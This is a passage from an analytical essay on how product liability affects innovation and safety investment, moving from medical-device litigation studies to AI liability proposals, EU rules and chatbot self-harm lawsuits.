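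The 40 percent figure is uncertain as well. Bad press about a type of device could both provoke lawsuits and put doctors off buying it, so Galasso and Luo compared each device under litigation with the same firm's other devices in the same technology area and year. With broadly defined areas, the estimated fall was 17 to 20 percentage points. With the narrowest areas, which separate hip joints by material, it was just under 10 points (a decline of about a quarter) and was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Bad press can least easily explain this last estimate, but it rests on few comparisons because the narrowest areas contain only about two types of device each.

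### Hidden reports and a Supreme Court ruling

Galasso and Luo also use two natural experiments, events that changed the chance of litigation for some devices and not others. The first arose from an FDA reporting programme. In the 1990s the agency received thousands of adverse event reports a month and had about 15 people to review them, so it let the makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. It kept these summaries out of its public database, later saying that their format was incompatible. The programme grew to 102 types of device and 5.8 million reports before Kaiser Health News revealed it in March 2019, and the FDA closed it that June.

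Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for products to sue over. Consistent with this, litigation became more likely as public reports accumulated, while additional hidden reports had no effect. Firms with hidden reports therefore faced fewer lawsuits for a given number of problems, and they introduced more new products.

The second experiment concerns federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot bring state liability claims over features of a device that the FDA has reviewed under premarket approval, its strictest procedure. In practice, this mostly protects manufacturers from claims about a device's design. Manufacturers of devices with 510(k) clearance can still face state claims, because that procedure sets no federal safety requirements specific to the device. One argument for preemption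 is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients, while a jury sees one person the device injured.

After the ruling, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices. Some lawsuits continued, often because lawyers alleged manufacturing defects, but they were no longer associated with a fall in new products. That fits the idea that defendants delay redesigns to protect themselves in court, since a redesign matters less in a case about how the old device was made.

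Both experiments confirm that litigation is associated with fewer new products, but their estimates of the effect are impossibly large. They imply that litigation lowers the probability of a new product by between 109 and 353 percentage points, and no probability can fall by more than 100. Galasso and Luo take these larger estimates as a sign that their main estimate may be too low. It seems more likely that the hidden reports and the ruling also affected new products in ways other than through litigation. For example, doctors can read the public database too, so hiding reports may have kept up demand as well as preventing lawsuits.

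*Riegel* may also have encouraged firms that faced no lawsuits. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals rose after the ruling in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors.

### Threatened and actual lawsuits

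To reconcile their results, Galasso and Luo distinguish the threat of lawsuits from lawsuits that have begun. A firm that might face a lawsuit later can reduce the risk by making its products safer now. Once lawsuits begin, the harm has already happened, and the firm has costs to meet and reasons to wait. The studies of insurance costs and damage caps concern the threat, and in both, more liability went with more innovation. The threat would deter nobody if lawsuits did not hurt the defendant. Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation overall. They suggest that a time limit on multidistrict litigation would bring new products back sooner.

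The DuPont case fits this distinction poorly. Galasso and Luo left the jaw and breast implants out of their data, so the 36 percent fall reflects suppliers' fear of lawsuits over other products. This threat did chill innovation, because it fell on companies that could not make the implants safer and earned almost nothing from them. The rise in high-risk approvals after *Riegel* also suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been holding some devices back, as the basic model predicts for riskier technologies.

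Product recalls affect competitors differently from litigation. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) found that when one device maker recalls a product, its rivals introduce more new devices, apparently because they face less competition. Recalls often accompany litigation, but Galasso and Luo's estimate for defendants hardly changes when they account for recalls. They think rivals hold back during litigation because it is more disruptive than a recall and creates more uncertainty. Until a case ends, firms may not know what safety standard courts and regulators will expect of new devices. The contrast between recalls and litigation may not hold outside devices. Krieger, Li and Thakor (2022) found that drug companies took on more projects after withdrawing a product, while their rivals took on fewer.

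## What the findings imply for safety investment in AI

Galasso and Luo wrote about AI before ChatGPT and similar systems existed. They prepared *Punishing Robots* for a 2017 conference, and the Brookings article dates from around 2021. Their examples are mostly driverless cars, surgical robots and internet-connected devices.

In the earlier text, Galasso and Luo ask how to divide liability between producers and users. As machines become more autonomous, users have fewer chances to prevent an accident, and producers often know more. The operator of a fleet of driverless cars, for example, has the data to warn of a hazard at once. Galasso and Luo therefore expect liability to shift towards producers but want users to keep some of it while machines still need supervision. Drivers find it hard to stay alert when the car does the driving. American investigators blamed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016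 partly on a driver who relied too much on the automation despite the manufacturer's warnings. Liability gives users a reason to train and pay attention, and it increases demand for products that are safer and easier to use.

Congress could instead let a federal agency set safety standards for AI and shield approved products from state lawsuits. Firms would then know their legal risk in advance, which usually encourages research, and would not have to satisfy different rules in different states. In September 2017, for example, fewer than half the states explicitly allowed any testing of driverless cars. But an agency may set standards before it understands the technology and then find them hard to change. Galasso and Luo don't say which consideration matters more.

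Galasso and Luo also warn that large suppliers of data and software may refuse to serve the riskiest uses, as polymer makers did with implants. Some chip makers also refused to supply chips for implants, according to a Medtronic executive they cite. They suggest exempting suppliers from liability where such refusals would block important products. They want the exemptions to be narrow, because an exempt supplier has no reason to turn away dangerous customers or charge them more.

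Many dangers of AI will appear only once it is in use, so the Brookings article recommends that firms report accidents to a central agency, as airlines and drug companies do. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines them only for complete AI systems, not for the general-purpose models inside them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If the reports were public, they would probably also lead to more lawsuits, as adverse event reports on medical devices did.

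Galasso and Luo see the press as another source of demand for safety, because newspaper reporting made the CT scandal a national issue. They worry about sensational coverage and about social media feeds that reinforce extreme views of a risk. Their remedies include competition among independent news outlets and more transparent algorithms.

### Would buyers pay for safer AI?

None of Galasso and Luo's studies measures research at an AI company, so applying their results to current models means extrapolating from medical devices. One difference is that hospitals could compare scanners by radiation dose, while buyers of AI have no equally simple measure of the harm a model might do.

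Businesses that build products on AI models may still have legal reasons to want safe models. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, negligence claims in English law are more likely to succeed against companies that build or deploy applications than against a model's developer, because the developer can hardly foresee every use of the model. These companies resemble the hospitals in the CT study and would presumably pay more for a model that made lawsuits against them less likely.

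Consumers have less reason to choose safer AI products because, as Logue points out in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky ones. Logue would make companies pay for all physical injuries from AI, whether or not they were at fault.

A CT overdose harms a patient of the hospital that bought the scanner, but AI can also harm people who have no connection with the buyer. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) discusses a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was responsible and took nearly a week to realize it. The reported loss was minor (the answers to a benchmark), but OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay to prevent it. In Galasso and Luo's model, a firm takes account of such harm only if the victims can sue or its reputation suffers. Liability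 may therefore matter more for AI than for CT scanners.

Another difference is whether a safer technology is ready to use. Iterative reconstruction was decades old when the scandal broke. Some AI safeguards are available now, including content filters, age checks and systems that require a person's approval before acting. But no developer has a proven method for making a highly capable model reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Galasso and Luo list a lack of safer technology among the conditions under which the chilling effect may dominate.

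Courts could also discourage safety measures by mistake. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) notes that American law treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what its maker intended. If a developer programs a car with the goal "do not crash", every crash departs from that intention, and the developer is strictly liable however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". In the basic model, it would mean a larger H for the safer technology, which is the problem the Cato Institute raises about new products.

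### Harm too large for a company to pay

The basic model assumes a firm can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. A safeguard that reduced the damage to $50 billion would save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way. A safeguard that made the disaster less likely would save the developer only a tenth of what it saved society.

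Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, analyze this problem for products such as driverless cars, which can injure third parties. They circulated the paper in 2024 and have since published it in the *Economic Journal*. In their model, AI causes ordinary accidents but may also cause extreme harm, for which full liability is impractical, so companies may give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that courts can reduce this excess autonomy, and make society better off, by making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents.

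An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose ordinary accidents cause $10 million of harm a year, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of the $100 billion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is then $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it. In total the developer bears $20 million of the $110 million. If it had to pay ten times the actual harm in ordinary accidents, its expected bill would be the full $110 million. The effect on research depends on which risk the research reduces:

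| Research that halves the risk of | Yearly saving to society | Developer's saving if it pays the actual harm | Developer's saving if it pays ten times the harm in ordinary accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and the disaster | $55 million | $10 million | $55 million |
| The disaster only | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |

When research reduces both risks together, the higher payments give the developer the right incentive, but they don't encourage research aimed only at the disaster. Chen and Hua likewise find that liability can produce the best level of autonomy and of research that reduces AI's risks in general, but not the best level of research aimed at extreme risks. Regulation that limits those risks directly can then work better. The right multiple would also be hard to choose, because it depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

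Chen and Hua also find that higher liability can benefit society even when it reduces research. So a fall in patents, the measure Galasso and Luo use, would not by itself prove that AI companies faced too much liability.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" for the most advanced AI, because society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. Evidence that a company knew of the danger helps plaintiffs, so fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

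### Early access for defenders

An AI model that finds software flaws helps both people who repair them and those who exploit them. A developer can give defenders access first. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how to combine this head start with liability for harm.

In the model Gans published in August, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. More liability makes the bank search harder, but the attacker expects the bank to repair the flaws and hurries to find one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so making the bank pay for only part of the damage from a breach may be better.

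A head start weakens this argument, because the bank can search while the attacker has no access. In the main case, where the bank initially has little exposure, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But a long head start delays access for everyone else who could benefit from the model. If they lose a lot from the delay, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. Depending on these losses, the best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it immediately.

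In Galasso and Luo's model, there is no attacker, and a safeguard lowers the probability of injury by a fixed amount. In Gans's model, the benefit of defence depends on how an attacker reacts. Galasso and Luo's finding that more liability encourages safety may therefore be a poor guide to security, where more spending on defence doesn't always prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

In 2026, Anthropic tried a form of staged access through Project Glasswing, which let selected firms use its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), other firms and independent researchers had to use much weaker models. Attackers may still have benefited, because once defenders disclose a flaw, anyone can exploit it on unpatched systems. A head start may therefore protect less in practice than in Gans's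 model.

### A bill to make the whole supply chain liable

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for US states. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, defines the most powerful general-purpose AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm. A victim can then collect the full damages from any one of them, which must then recover the others' shares. If a small company that built an app goes bankrupt, the developer of the underlying model may have to pay that company's share.

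The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) gives the rationale. Developers are best placed to prevent harm because they control the design, training data and testing, but their contracts often shift liability to smaller companies that can do little to make the model safer. The bill would void contracts that require others to cover a developer's liability under it.

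One objection to the bill, based on the experience of implant suppliers, is that a wealthy company may refuse to serve risky fields such as medicine if it might have to pay for its customers' mistakes. Some polymer suppliers relied on customers' promises to cover legal costs, but the bill would prevent AI developers from doing the same.

This objection is weaker for most leading AI developers than it was for DuPont. They can make their models safer and earn far more from those models than DuPont earned from jaw implants. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can also monitor those customers and charge more for risky uses. In the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo cite a theoretical argument by Hay and Spier (2005) that suppliers should pay what bankrupt producers can't, provided the suppliers can tell safe customers from dangerous ones.

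The objection is stronger for companies that publish their models for anyone to download. They can't monitor users or charge them according to risk, yet the bill would often still treat them as the manufacturer after someone else had removed the safeguards. Companies that host models for others would count as distributors, although they don't control the design. The proximate cause requirement should protect some of these companies in court. But winning in court was expensive for DuPont, so a good legal defence may not keep such companies in the market.

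The bill partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern about developers who avoid looking for dangers. Courts would consider whether a developer had tested its model adequately, and could count missing test records or incident reports against the developer. But complying with regulations would not by itself protect a company from liability, so the bill offers little of the certainty that Galasso and Luo associate with federal preemption.

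### The new European rules

The European Union has had common rules on product liability since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The revised directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves such losses to the customer. In Galasso and Luo's model, these rules would encourage research on preventing injuries but do little for research on preventing financial mistakes.

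De Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, argues that the reform extends product liability to AI but is still limited in how well it can compensate victims, partly because claims are hard to prove. A separate AI Liability Directive would have presumed fault in many cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. Some lawmakers now want new rules on AI liability, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The centrist parties disagreed over the idea in October 2026. In Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament says, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," and rejects special treatment for AI.

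### Chatbots and self-harm by minors

Lawsuits over chatbots are an early example of how AI companies behave under legal pressure. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes lawsuits by several families whose children had been talking to chatbots and took their own lives. The families allege that the companies failed to provide adequate warnings or safeguards.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections that week, including messages that direct users to a suicide helpline. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others.

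OpenAI followed a similar sequence. The parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in August 2025. A week later, it announced parental controls for ChatGPT, which it introduced at the end of September.

More lawsuits followed on October 14, 2026, when eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

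AI companies changed their products much faster than the device makers in Galasso and Luo's study of mass litigation, who held back new products until the cases ended. One likely reason is that a company can update a chatbot within days and without a regulator's clearance. Waiting is also riskier, because an unsafe chatbot stays in use during a lawsuit and can cause further harm. Helpline messages and parental controls are also comparatively cheap to add, more like the dose alerts on CT scanners than iterative reconstruction.

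The order of events doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the changes. The deaths received wide press coverage, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the following month. The companies may already have been developing some of these safeguards. A study like Galasso and Luo's would need a comparison group, such as safeguards against dangers that had not led to lawsuits, and data on both groups from before the first case.
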